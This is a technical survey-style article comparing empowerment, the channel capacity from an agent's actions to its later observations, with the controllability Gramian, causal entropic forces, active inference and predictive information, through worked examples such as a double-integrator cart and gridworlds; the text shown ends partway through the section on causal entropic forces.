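# Empowerment compared with predictive information, causal entropic forces, expected free energy and controllability

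## What is being compared, and what would count as a unification

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general measure of how good a situation is for an animal or robot with no particular task. It belongs to a family of proposals called intrinsic motivation, which are rules for behaviour that use only the structure of the agent and its surroundings and need no outside reward. Several other members of the family, and one older idea from control engineering, look much like empowerment mathematically. Researchers have claimed that empowerment equals one of them, contains another, or is part of a third. Some of these claims are theorems, while others are only observations that two formulas have similar ingredients.

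### The perception-action loop

The usual starting point is a model in which an agent and its world take turns. At each time step the world is in some state S. The agent receives an observation O, which may reveal all or only part of the state, and picks an action A. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state, and the cycle repeats. Klyubin and colleagues draw this perception-action loop as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly influences.

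The horizon, T, is the number of time steps over which a quantity looks ahead. An agent that starts in state s at step 0 takes the actions A₀ to A_{T−1} and then receives the observation O_T. (The 2005 papers use S for the sensor and R for the rest of the world, so their S is the O used here.)

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random quantity:

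$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one quantity removes from the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If someone rolls a fair die and announces only whether the number is odd or even, three numbers remain possible. The uncertainty falls from log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the announcement carries 1 bit about the number. Mutual information is symmetric, so the number also carries 1 bit about the announcement.

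A channel is a fixed table of probabilities p(y | x) for each output y given each input x. How much information gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input, and the channel capacity is the most that any choice achieves:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

On a three-key keypad where the first key prints "a" and the other two print "b", someone who presses all three keys equally often transmits 0.92 bits per press. Pressing the first key half the time transmits 1 bit, which is the maximum and therefore the keypad's capacity. Klyubin and colleagues stress that mutual information treats the input X and the output Y alike and does not indicate cause, whereas capacity assumes that someone has complete control over the input.

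### Empowerment

Empowerment is the channel capacity from the agent's action sequence to the observation at the end of the horizon, from a given starting state:

$$\mathcal{E}_T(s) = \max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1})} I(A_0,\dots,A_{T-1};\,O_T \mid S_0=s)$$

The sequence of T actions acts as the message sent, and the observation T steps later acts as the message received. Empowerment is the largest mutual information between them over all probability distributions on action sequences. In this basic version the plan is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes all T actions in advance.

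The 2005 equations leave the starting state implicit. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) makes it explicit, and the difference can be large. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), by the same researchers, gives the example of an agent on an endless grid with four reliable moves and a sensor that reports its coordinates. The agent's empowerment is 2 bits if it knows where it starts, but zero if it has no idea, because it then can't infer anything about which move it made from the coordinates it reads afterwards.

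Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted such a quantity because designers have to rebuild hand-made utility functions for every task. Evolution has a related difficulty. In *Empowerment*, their companion paper of 2005, they point out that death is a rare and crude form of feedback, and that populations are often small. They wanted something local that any organism could use to tell better situations from worse ones. Their examples are sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a bank account. In each case, having more means being able to do more. Players of the board game Othello similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Klyubin and colleagues summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

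Empowerment uses a channel rather than a count of available actions, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. The channel ends at the agent's own sensor so that effects the agent doesn't perceive don't count. For example, if a patient can make a certain neuron fire but never perceives any effect of it, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron firing. Whether organisms behave as if they maximised empowerment is a separate question, and Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the work so far was not conclusive.

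#### Example: a grid with walls

An agent on a square grid can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. It sees its own position, nothing is random, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. In the middle of the grid the five actions lead to five different cells, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner two of the moves run into walls, so the agent can reach only three cells and empowerment drops to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The agent reaches that value only if it produces the three outcomes equally often. If it picked among the five actions uniformly at random, it would stay put three times in five and transmit only 1.37 bits.

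In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations the agent can bring about. On an endless grid, the agent can reach 2T² + 2T + 1 cells in T steps. For five steps that is 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere on the grid.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. If the agent can push the box and see it, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because arriving at the same cell with the box in a different place counts as a different outcome. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers the value nearby, to as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, the value stays at 5.93 bits across the whole grid, so empowerment depends on the agent's sensor as well as on the world.

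#### Example: two unreliable actions

An agent has two actions, left and right, each of which produces the other's result 10% of the time. If it uses both equally often, it sees both results equally often, so the uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. Knowing the action reduces this to 0.47 bits, the uncertainty of the 90/10 coin. The action therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the result, and because the set-up is symmetric, no other mixture of the two actions gives more. An agent that chose left nine times in ten would transmit about 0.21 bits.

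Both results are still reachable despite the failures, so counting options would still give 1 bit, nearly double the right answer. Capacity differs from a count mainly because outcomes the agent cannot reliably select contribute less. When the noise is less symmetric, there is usually no short formula for the capacity, so researchers compute it iteratively with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

#### What the number describes

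The maximum in the formula is over the possible distributions of the agent's actions. The distribution that achieves the capacity generally differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the set of actions, but not on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). "Maximising empowerment" therefore usually means moving to states where empowerment is high, for instance by choosing at each step the action whose expected next state has the highest empowerment.

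The horizon is a free choice, and if it is too long, empowerment can barely differ between states. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) computes empowerment for a small gridworld at several horizons. At 32 steps the agent could get almost anywhere from almost anywhere, so empowerment was about the same in most cells. An agent maximizing empowerment would then have little reason to prefer one cell to another.

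### Four neighbouring quantities

Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and future of a process, here the agent's sensor stream. Causal path entropy is the entropy of the possible future paths from a system's present state over a fixed horizon, and a causal entropic force pushes the system towards states where this entropy is higher. Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, scores each policy by its expected free energy, written G, where lower is better. G is the sum of risk (how far the outcomes predicted under the policy diverge from those the agent prefers) and ambiguity (how uncertain observations would remain if the hidden states were known). Controllability is whether inputs can steer a system to any state. For linear systems, its degree can be measured with the controllability Gramian, a matrix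 that records how far a unit of input energy can move the system in each direction.

These are different types of object. Empowerment and causal path entropy assign a number to a state, expected free energy assigns one to a policy, predictive information depends on the agent's actual behavior, and the controllability Gramian is a matrix. So any equation between two of them involves an extra step, such as fixing a policy, taking a maximum over policies or reducing a matrix to a single number. Much of the disagreement in this literature is about whether that step is harmless.

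### Five grades of connection

Writers on the subject use "generalises", "is equivalent to" and "is closely related to" rather freely. Five narrower terms separate the cases.

- An identity holds when a formula, valid for every system in a stated class, gives one quantity exactly from the other. In worlds without randomness, empowerment is identical to the logarithm of the number of reachable observations. Every fact about the count is then a fact about empowerment, within that class. The two unreliable actions lie outside it, and there the identity fails.

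- A special case arises when fixing a setting or removing a term in a general quantity yields the other exactly. One-step empowerment is the special case T = 1 of T-step empowerment. What one proves about the general quantity holds for the special case, and the reverse does not follow. Much depends on how often the condition is met in practice.

- A bound is an inequality: one quantity can never exceed the other, or some function of it. The gap between them may be large.

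- Two quantities share a template when one can write both in a general form with different parts filled in, and neither implies the other. Empowerment and predictive information are both mutual informations between something earlier and something later, but the earlier thing is the agent's actions in one and its past observations in the other, and only empowerment includes a maximum. Methods of calculation often transfer between such quantities. Theorems and behaviour need not.

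- A resemblance is a likeness of motive, or of results in some examples, with no formula behind it. Klyubin and colleagues found that in a 10 × 10 maze the cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be those with a short average distance to all other cells. They added that the two measures would part company if a predator entered the maze. Being eaten makes every action equivalent and sends empowerment to zero, while the distances stay as they were.

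Bounds are the easiest of these to over-read. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), for example, compares two measures of the power a person has when interacting with a robot. One is a version of empowerment that lets the person react along the way. The other, individual power, combines the probabilities that the person would attain each goal on a list if they were pursuing it. The paper relates them through goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal and the path that events take. Its main theorem is that goal revelation is at most the empowerment and at least a quantity that increases with individual power.

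A person who can attain many different goals is therefore guaranteed a certain amount of empowerment. High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can attain many goals, because an interface can give someone enormous influence over things that matter to none of their goals. Empowerment is then high while goal revelation is low. Goal revelation can also be at its maximum when attainment is zero, as when someone rewires the controls so that each goal reliably produces the wrong outcome. In simulations of random one-step environments, the inequalities held every time. But the measures agreed on which state was best only about half the time, even though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues had built one set of environments to exclude both kinds of failure. Agents that maximised different measures could therefore end up in quite different states.

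A real unification would show that some of these quantities are equal, or that one is a special case of another, under conditions that hold in situations people care about. Fitting them all into a shared template is a weaker result, because almost any two information measures fit a loose enough template.

### Who holds what

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, hold that empowerment and several related measures are special cases of one general formula, which measures how sensitive a system is to its agent's actions. Friston and colleagues hold that empowerment is a special case of active inference. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, takes up that claim and defends a broader one, that empowerment, active inference and the maximum occupancy principle are all ways of maximising entropy under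 constraints. Under the maximum occupancy principle, agents act to maximise the entropy of their future paths through actions and states. Ramírez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues, who introduced the principle, present it as an alternative to empowerment and active inference, and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still compares agents built on it with agents built on active inference as rivals. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, treat expected free energy, empowerment and predictive information as separate objectives that can be swapped within the same kind of agent. Salge and colleagues, in their 2013 survey, describe empowerment as more a complement to predictive information and curiosity-based methods than a competitor.

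### Notation

Capital A stands for actions, S for states, O for observations, T for the horizon and G for expected free energy, and logarithms are to base 2 unless a formula has "ln". In a linear system the state is a vector that evolves as

$$s_{t+1} = M s_t + B a_t + \text{noise}$$

where the dynamics matrix M describes what the system does on its own and the input matrix B describes how actions push it. Control textbooks usually write A for the dynamics matrix; M avoids a clash with the actions.

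## Controllability: an exact match in linear systems

Control engineers studied how inputs can change a system's state decades before anyone proposed empowerment. In a linear system with Gaussian noise and limited input power, an exact formula gives empowerment in terms of the controllability Gramian and the power limit. The formula applies only to this narrow class of systems.

Take a cart on a frictionless track. Its state consists of a position and a velocity. At each step the position grows by the current velocity, and the agent's push adds to the velocity:

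$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Control engineers call this system the double integrator. If the cart starts at rest at position 0 and receives the pushes a₀ and a₁, then two steps later its velocity is a₀ + a₁ but its position is only a₀, because a₁ comes too late to change the position.

### Kalman's test

Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960 gave control theory a simple check of whether inputs can steer a linear system from any state to any other. With n state variables, one lines up the columns of

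$$[\,B,\;MB,\;\dots,\;M^{n-1}B\,]$$

and the system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n. The column MᵏB describes what a unit of input does to the state k steps after it takes effect, so the condition is that inputs at different times push the state in n independent directions. For the cart, B = (0, 1) and MB = (1, 1). These are independent, so the cart passes.

A cart with a motor a hundred times weaker would pass the test too, because the test ignores how much input energy control takes. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) gives a case where this matters. An earlier study had rated networks by how many nodes need their own input to make the whole network controllable. Genetic regulatory networks seemed to need a great many, which apparently contradicts biologists' findings about reprogramming cells. Summers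 and colleagues conclude that measures based on input energy are more useful in practice.

### The Gramian and the energy of a move

The energy of an input sequence is the sum of its squares. The controllability Gramian over T steps is

$$W=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}M^kBB^\top (M^\top)^k$$

where ⊤ marks the transpose of a matrix. The least energy that takes the system from the origin to a state x in T steps is x<sup>⊤</sup>W⁻¹x. Cortesi, Summers and Lygeros (2014), in *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics*, give the continuous-time version of this formula, along with the input that achieves the minimum. If W has no inverse, some states are out of reach at any price.

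For the cart over two steps,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Reaching position 1 with velocity 1 takes one unit of energy, used in a single push of 1 at the start. Reaching position 1 and stopping there takes two, because the agent has to push by 1 and then brake by 1.

The states reachable with one unit of energy fill an ellipse. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of W, and their half-lengths are the square roots of the eigenvalues. The cart's eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38, so the half-lengths are 1.62 and 0.62. Position and velocity increase together along the long axis and change in opposite directions along the short one. *A Controllability Gramain Shaping with LMI Constraints under Bures--Wasserstein Distance* (2026) uses the same construction and takes the unevenness of the ellipse as a measure of how much easier some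 directions are to control than others.

### From the Gramian to empowerment

To get empowerment, treat the whole action sequence as one long vector **a** = (a₀, …, a_{T−1}). Repeatedly applying the linear rule gives

$$s_T=M^Ts_0+F\,\mathbf a+z,\qquad F=[\,M^{T-1}B,\;\dots,\;MB,\;B\,]$$

where Mᵀ⁠ here means M multiplied by itself T times. F is the stacked input-to-state matrix, and multiplying it by its own transpose gives the Gramian: FF<sup>⊤</sup> = W. The term z is noise on the final reading, independent and with variance 1 in each component. Some noise is essential, because as Salge and colleagues point out, the capacity becomes infinite as the noise vanishes. An agent with perfectly precise actions and sensors could hide an unlimited message in the decimal places. A limit on input power is essential for a similar reason, since an agent could otherwise drown out any noise by acting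 more strongly. The limit P applies to the average total energy of the action sequence.

Under such a limit the best input distribution is Gaussian. If the actions have covariance matrix K, the final state has covariance FKF<sup>⊤</sup> + I, and once the actions are known only the noise covariance I remains. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance plus a constant. The constants cancel, which leaves

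$$I(\mathbf a;s_T)=\tfrac12\log_2\det(I+FKF^\top)$$

The remaining task is to choose K. A singular value decomposition rotates the inputs and the states so that F becomes diagonal. The problem then splits into separate channels, each of which is one pattern of pushes that moves the state along one axis of the ellipse. The gain gᵢ of each channel is a squared singular value of F, which is the same thing as an eigenvalue of W. Empowerment is the best total over all ways of dividing the power:

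$$\mathcal E=\max_{\sum p_i\le P}\;\sum_i\tfrac12\log_2(1+g_ip_i)$$

The solution is water-filling, the rule that divides a limited signal power among directions so as to carry the most information. Direction i receives

$$p_i=\max\!\left(0,\;\mu-\frac1{g_i}\right)$$

The allocation is like pouring P units of water into a vessel whose floor has height 1/gᵢ in column i, where μ is the level the surface reaches. Directions with a high gain have a low floor and fill first, while directions whose floor is above the surface get no water.

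*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) gives the same formula but describes the gains as singular values rather than their squares. For the cart, this would make the gains 1.62 and 0.62 and the empowerment too low.

#### The cart's empowerment

The cart's gains are 2.62 and 0.38, so the floors are their reciprocals, 0.38 and 2.62. With P = 1, the water stays below the higher floor, so all the power goes to the direction in which position and velocity move together. Empowerment is then ½ log₂(1 + 2.62) = 0.93 bits. Splitting the power evenly between the two directions would transmit 0.73 bits.

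The other direction receives power only when P exceeds 2.62 − 0.38 = 2.24. At P = 10 the water level is 6.5, the two directions receive 6.12 and 3.88 units, and empowerment is 2.70 bits. An even split would now yield 2.68 bits, so the allocation matters mostly when power is scarce.

So far the agent has observed its full state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds a sensor matrix C, which replaces F by CF. If the cart's agent observes only the position, one direction with gain 1 remains, and at P = 1 empowerment drops to 0.50 bits. If it observes only the velocity, the gain is 2 and empowerment is 0.79 bits. Kalman's test does not include sensors, so the match with the plain Gramian holds only for an agent that observes its full state.

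### Which measure of controllability empowerment follows

Engineers can reduce the Gramian to a single number in several ways. The trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) measures average controllability over all directions, the smallest eigenvalue measures controllability in the worst direction, and the log-determinant measures the volume of the set of states that one unit of energy can reach. Which of these measures empowerment follows depends on the power level.

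At low power only the best direction gets any water. Empowerment is then exactly ½ log₂(1 + λP), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of W, and the other eigenvalues are irrelevant. At high power every direction gets some, and the water-filling sum becomes

$$\mathcal E=\tfrac12\log_2\det W+\tfrac n2\log_2\frac{P+\operatorname{tr}W^{-1}}{n}$$

As P grows, the trace of W⁻¹ becomes negligible compared with P, leaving half the log-determinant plus a term that is the same for every system with n state variables. At high power, ranking systems by empowerment therefore amounts to ranking them by log-determinant.

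If an agent spreads a small amount of power evenly over all its inputs instead of optimising the allocation, it transmits information in proportion to the trace of W. The smallest eigenvalue does not determine the information on its own at either low or high power. Water-filling gives the worst direction no power when total power is low, and when total power is high, that direction contributes one term among several.

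These differences can reverse a ranking, as in a comparison between the cart and two water tanks where a pump can fill or drain only one of them. The levels stay constant when the pump is off, so M is the identity matrix, and B = (2, 0). The agent cannot affect the other tank, so the system fails Kalman's test.

| Over two steps | Cart | Two tanks, one pump |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | no |
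| Trace of W | 3 | 8 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.38 | 0 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2.62 | 8 |
| log₂ det W | 0 | −∞ |
| Empowerment, P = 1 | 0.93 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Empowerment, P = 10 | 2.70 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Empowerment, P = 100 | 5.69 bits | 4.82 bits |

The uncontrollable system has more empowerment until P reaches about 26. Empowerment can be positive whenever the agent controls anything, but the log-determinant is minus infinity if even one direction is unreachable. Conversely, the cart with a motor a hundred times weaker is controllable but has only about 0.0002 bits of empowerment at P = 1.

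The growth of empowerment with power P gives the number of controllable directions, as Kalman's test does. At high power, each fourfold increase in P adds about one bit for every direction the agent can control. From P = 100 to P = 400, empowerment rises by 1.97 bits for the cart and 1.00 for the tanks, matching the cart's two controllable directions and the tanks' one. The full curve of empowerment against power determines every non-zero eigenvalue of the Gramian, but not the eigenvectors, so it doesn't identify the directions.

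### The same value in every state

In the derivation, the starting state appears only in the term Mᵀ⁠s₀. The agent knows where it starts, so this term shifts every outcome by the same known amount and doesn't change the mutual information. A cart at rest at position 0 and a cart moving fast past position 1,000 both have an empowerment of 0.93 bits at P = 1. The same is true of every linear system whose noise and power limit don't depend on the state: its empowerment is the same in every starting state.

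An agent that seeks states of high empowerment therefore has no reason to prefer one state over another. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical empowerment controller, which at each step computes the gradient of empowerment with respect to the state and pushes the system toward higher empowerment. In a linear system the gradient is zero everywhere, so the controller does nothing.

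The classical empowerment controller probes the system with imagined random actions centred on zero, then derives the real action separately. Chung and colleagues' controller lets the imagined actions have a non-zero average, optimises that average, and executes its first step. They note that the average matters only if it changes the channel. In a linear system F is the same whatever the agent does, so this controller would not favour any action either. In nonlinear systems F varies from place to place, so researchers linearise around each state in turn. Chung and colleagues' simulated hopper, for example, recovered from a fall and settled into a crouch without a recovery goal, because the crouch was the more controllable posture.

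Empowerment is therefore useful for comparing linear systems, but not for comparing states within one system. It can help an engineer choose a motor or decide where to put it. Control theorists already use the Gramian for this.

### Choosing actuators

Summers and colleagues modelled the European power grid with 74 nodes and asked where to add ten high-voltage links to help stabilise it. A link can join any two nodes, so there are 2,701 possible links and about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten of them, far too many to try them all.

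The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds whichever actuator helps most. A measure is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if adding an actuator to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one. If the measure is submodular and never decreases as actuators are added, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement.

The total Gramian is the sum of the individual actuators' Gramians, so its trace is additive, and ranking the actuators by their individual traces gives the exact optimum for that measure. Summers and colleagues proved that the rank and the log-determinant are submodular. The smallest eigenvalue is not submodular. In their three-variable counterexample, a third actuator adds 0.001 to it when only the second is present, and 0.033 when the first two are.

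In random systems with 25 states and up to 7 actuators, greedy selection by trace produced a few very large eigenvalues and neglected the small ones. Selection by log-determinant was a compromise between increasing the large eigenvalues and increasing the small ones. In one such system, where every possible selection could be checked, greedy selection by log-determinant reached about 99% of the optimum, far above the guaranteed fraction.

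They also claimed a guarantee for the average control energy, which is proportional to the trace of W⁻¹. Olshevsky (2016), in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*, showed that this was wrong. The proof had assumed that if one symmetric matrix is larger than another, meaning that their difference has no negative eigenvalues, then its square is larger too. This is true of positive numbers but not always of matrices. Olshevsky's counterexample is a stable two-variable system with five possible inputs. Adding a certain pair of them cuts the average energy by 0.003449 when two other inputs are present, and by 0.003509 when the third is present as well. The increase is less than 2%, but any increase disproves the theorem. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) records the correction and recommends the log-determinant or the rank as substitutes.

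The guarantee also holds for empowerment if every actuator has its own fixed power p. The quantity to maximise is then ½ log₂ det(I + pW), and the argument for the log-determinant carries over. Summers and colleagues had to assume that the system is controllable from the start, because the log-determinant is minus infinity for an uncontrollable system. Empowerment doesn't need this assumption, because the noise term I makes its value 0 bits when there are no actuators.

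Empowerment, however, involves a maximum over ways of dividing one power budget, and whether it is submodular depends on whether the actuators overlap. *Sub-Modularity of Waterfilling with Applications to Online Basestation Allocation* (2014) proves that the water-filled capacity of separate parallel channels is submodular, which covers the case where each actuator moves the state in its own direction.

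The rule can fail when actuators overlap. Suppose an agent on a plane acts for one step with P = 1, and the available actuators push east, north and north-east with equal strength. Each adds its push to the state, and the final reading has unit noise.

- With only the east actuator, empowerment is 0.50 bits. Adding the north-east actuator raises it to 0.72, a gain of 0.22.
- With the east and north actuators, empowerment is 0.58 bits. Adding the north-east actuator raises it to 0.82, a gain of 0.24.

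The gain is larger when more actuators are already present. With all three actuators, the agent can put power into a joint push to the north-east with a gain of 2, and no direction is that good with only the east and north actuators. If each actuator had its own unit of power, the gains would be 0.40 and 0.29 bits, so returns would diminish as they should. Returns also diminish in this example when the shared budget is raised to P = 10.

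The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't hold in general for empowerment with a shared budget, and it is most likely to fail when power is low. The greedy algorithm can still perform well, and in the example it finds the best pair.

The same goes for sensors. *Sub-modularity and Antenna Selection in MIMO systems* (2011) proves diminishing returns for the mutual information of a radio link as receiving antennas are added, and an agent's sensors play the same role as those antennas. But water-filling depends only on the singular values of F, which are the same for its transpose, so transposing the east, north and north-east example gives a counterexample for three sensors with the same numbers.

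### Noise along the way, and how much of the past matters

All these numbers assume that noise affects only the final reading. Under that assumption, lengthening the horizon from two steps to ten, with the same total P = 1, raises the cart's empowerment from 0.93 to 4.29 bits, because an early push has more time to move the cart.

Suppose instead that the reading is perfect but every push has a random error of variance 1. The system amplifies or damps the errors just as it does the pushes, so the noise in the final state has covariance W, and W cancels out of the empowerment. At P = 1, empowerment is 0.58 bits at every horizon from two steps up, regardless of the strength of the motor or the shape of the ellipse. It depends on the dynamics only through the number of controllable directions.

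Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, worked out the general case for linear systems in continuous time, with noise throughout the motion and in the sensor. They write the control signal as a sum of fixed shapes with independent random amplitudes. The eigenvectors of the Gramian determine how the useful shapes move the final state, and a system with n state variables needs at most n shapes per input. An iterative version of water-filling then sets the variances of the amplitudes. The calculation is efficient because it doesn't require working out the shapes themselves.

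Their main finding is that only a limited stretch of the recent past matters. They simulated three systems with six state variables each and time constants of 3, 1.3 and 0.6 seconds. The time constant measures how slowly the effect of an input fades. For a given power, empowerment peaked at a particular horizon, which was shorter in the systems with shorter time constants. A leaky tank with time constant τ shows why. Early inputs have mostly leaked away by the time of the reading, so the best control signal grows exponentially towards the end, with 86% of its energy in the last τ seconds.

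In the simulations, empowerment settled at about 1.98 bits as the time constant went to zero, however long the control lasted. This happened even though a system with a very short time constant loses the effect of past inputs almost instantly. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby attribute the result to the ratio between the control Gramian and the corresponding noise matrix, which tends to a constant. Strong damping removes old noise as fast as it removes old control signals. If the only noise had been a fixed amount on the final reading, damping would have driven empowerment to zero.

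For a perfect sensor, they obtain a finite, non-zero long-horizon limit for the capacity in systems whose modes all decay or all grow. The cart fits neither case, because its velocity neither decays nor grows. With an imperfect sensor, the capacity falls to zero as the horizon grows, because the sensor noise in their model accumulates over time. This may account for part of the decline after the peak.

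They also conclude that, at very short horizons, empowerment shrinks in proportion to the horizon. This is harder to accept because the derivation keeps the control signal's strength fixed as the horizon shrinks, while a limit on total energy allows a shorter, stronger burst. In the leaky tank with a perfect sensor, their own capacity formula gives the same value at every horizon.

### Gramians, entropy and estimation

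*From Controllability to Information* (de Andrade Silva, 2025) tries to tie the Gramian to other information measures. It studies a damped oscillator, for which the standard equations give the infinite-horizon Gramian a determinant of 1/(16ζ²ω⁴), where ζ is the damping factor and ω the natural frequency. The system therefore takes more energy to steer when damping is heavier or oscillation is faster. With no damping, the integral that defines the Gramian diverges. The paper uses a finite value for this case, which de Andrade Silva adopts from earlier discussions without deriving it.

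The paper also proposes that the determinants of the Gramian and the Fisher information matrix have a constant product. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, so under this proposal systems that are easy to steer would be hard to estimate. This can't be a general law, because installing a better sensor raises the Fisher information and leaves the Gramian unchanged. De Andrade Silva says that the links are inferred and that a rigorous derivation would need an explicit estimation problem.

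The proposed link between the log-determinant and entropy is partly sound. If random Gaussian inputs of equal strength drive a linear system, the entropy of the final state is half the log-determinant of W plus a constant. The paper also extends the link to thermodynamic entropy, but no such derivation supports that step.

### Empowerment per joule

Because the power limit P limits energy, empowerment can also be measured per unit of energy. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, define empowerment per joule as the largest ratio of mutual information to expected energy use over all distributions of action sequences. They also define a curve that gives the highest empowerment for each energy limit, and they recommend reporting the curve in preference to the ratio.

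In a linear system with noise on the final reading, and with energy measured as squared input, this curve is the water-filling curve. The ratio of empowerment to energy is highest when the agent barely acts. For the cart, it is 0.27 bits per unit of energy at P = 10 and 0.93 at P = 1, and it approaches 1.89 as P goes to zero. This limit equals λ/(2 ln 2), where λ is again the largest eigenvalue of the Gramian, so under these conventions it is a rescaled version of a standard controllability measure.

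It is also an odd target for a designer, because the most efficient agent is one that does almost nothing. If the cart's electronics use one unit of energy regardless of what the agent does, the ratio instead peaks at 0.47 bits per unit, at a control budget of about 1.2. Takahashi and Hayashi warn about this sensitivity to idle energy. They ask researchers to report idle energy separately, say whether sensing and computing count, and avoid setups in which a "wait" action that uses no energy appears to transmit information.

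They also suggest a physical scale for comparison. Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of memory, which at room temperature corresponds to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. For learning, they derive a bound at this scale, assuming mainly that the system reuses its memory and that the energy used to reset it is counted. For empowerment, they call the scale plausible but do not prove it. Their only worked example is also about learning, and it puts the improvement from a smaller to a larger language model at roughly 0.1 bits per joule of training energy.

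## Causal entropic forces: moving towards states with more possible futures

The controllability Gramian describes what an agent's inputs can do to a system, whereas causal path entropy measures how varied the system's possible futures are, whether the variety comes from those inputs or from something else. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed that a force towards states with more varied futures could produce adaptive behaviour, including tool use and cooperation. Their simulations are striking, but their definition, taken literally, seems to give zero force for the systems they simulated.

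### The force law

A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, and thermal motion tends to crumple them. Physicists call this an entropic force. It equals the temperature times the gradient of the entropy, so it points in the direction where the number of possible arrangements grows fastest.

Wissner-Gross and Freer replace arrangements with paths. They group together all the paths of duration T that start from the same present state s, and define the causal path entropy of that state as

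$$S_c(s)=-k_B\int p(x\mid s)\,\ln p(x\mid s)\,\mathcal Dx$$

The integral runs over all paths x, and p(x | s) is the probability that the system follows path x, averaged over everything its surroundings might do. Boltzmann's constant k_B only supplies physical units. The causal entropic force is

$$F(s)=\theta\,\nabla S_c(s)$$

where θ, the causal path temperature, sets the strength of the force. (Their paper writes T_c for θ and τ for the horizon.) The force has no other free parameters. It vanishes if the horizon shrinks to zero, if the dynamics are the same everywhere, or if the system and its surroundings are deterministic.

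To calculate the force, they consider a mechanical system in contact with a heat reservoir. At short, regular intervals the reservoir gives a random Gaussian kick to the parts on which the force acts. The force in direction j then becomes

$$F_j(s)=-\frac{2\theta}{\theta_r}\int f_j\;p(x\mid s)\,\ln p(x\mid s)\,\mathcal Dx$$

where f_j is the first random kick in that direction and θ_r is the temperature of the reservoir. Wissner-Gross and Freer read this as an average over possible first kicks, weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths that each kick opens up. The imagined futures contain only noise, friction and the system's own mechanics, and leave out anything the causal entropic force might do later on.

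### The four simulations

In the simplest simulation, a particle in a two-dimensional box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Under ordinary diffusion, only the particle's average position drifts to the centre, while its most likely position stays where it started.

The next system was a pole hinged to a cart, with the force acting only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up from a hanging position and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer attribute this to an upright pole's ability to reach any other angle with little energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which limits the variety of its angular momentum.

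The tool puzzle resembles tests used with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stands for the animal. One small disc sits in a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lies outside. Under the causal entropic force, the large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, which released the trapped one. It then pushed the freed disc around in what Wissner-Gross and Freer call a sort of "play".

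In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle, and a string joined the handles. Pulling both ends together moved a target object much more effectively than pulling one end or pulling at different times. The discs started at unequal distances, so they had to coordinate their timing to keep the string from slipping away. The discs, each moving under its own causal entropic force, lined up, pushed down together and brought the target within reach.

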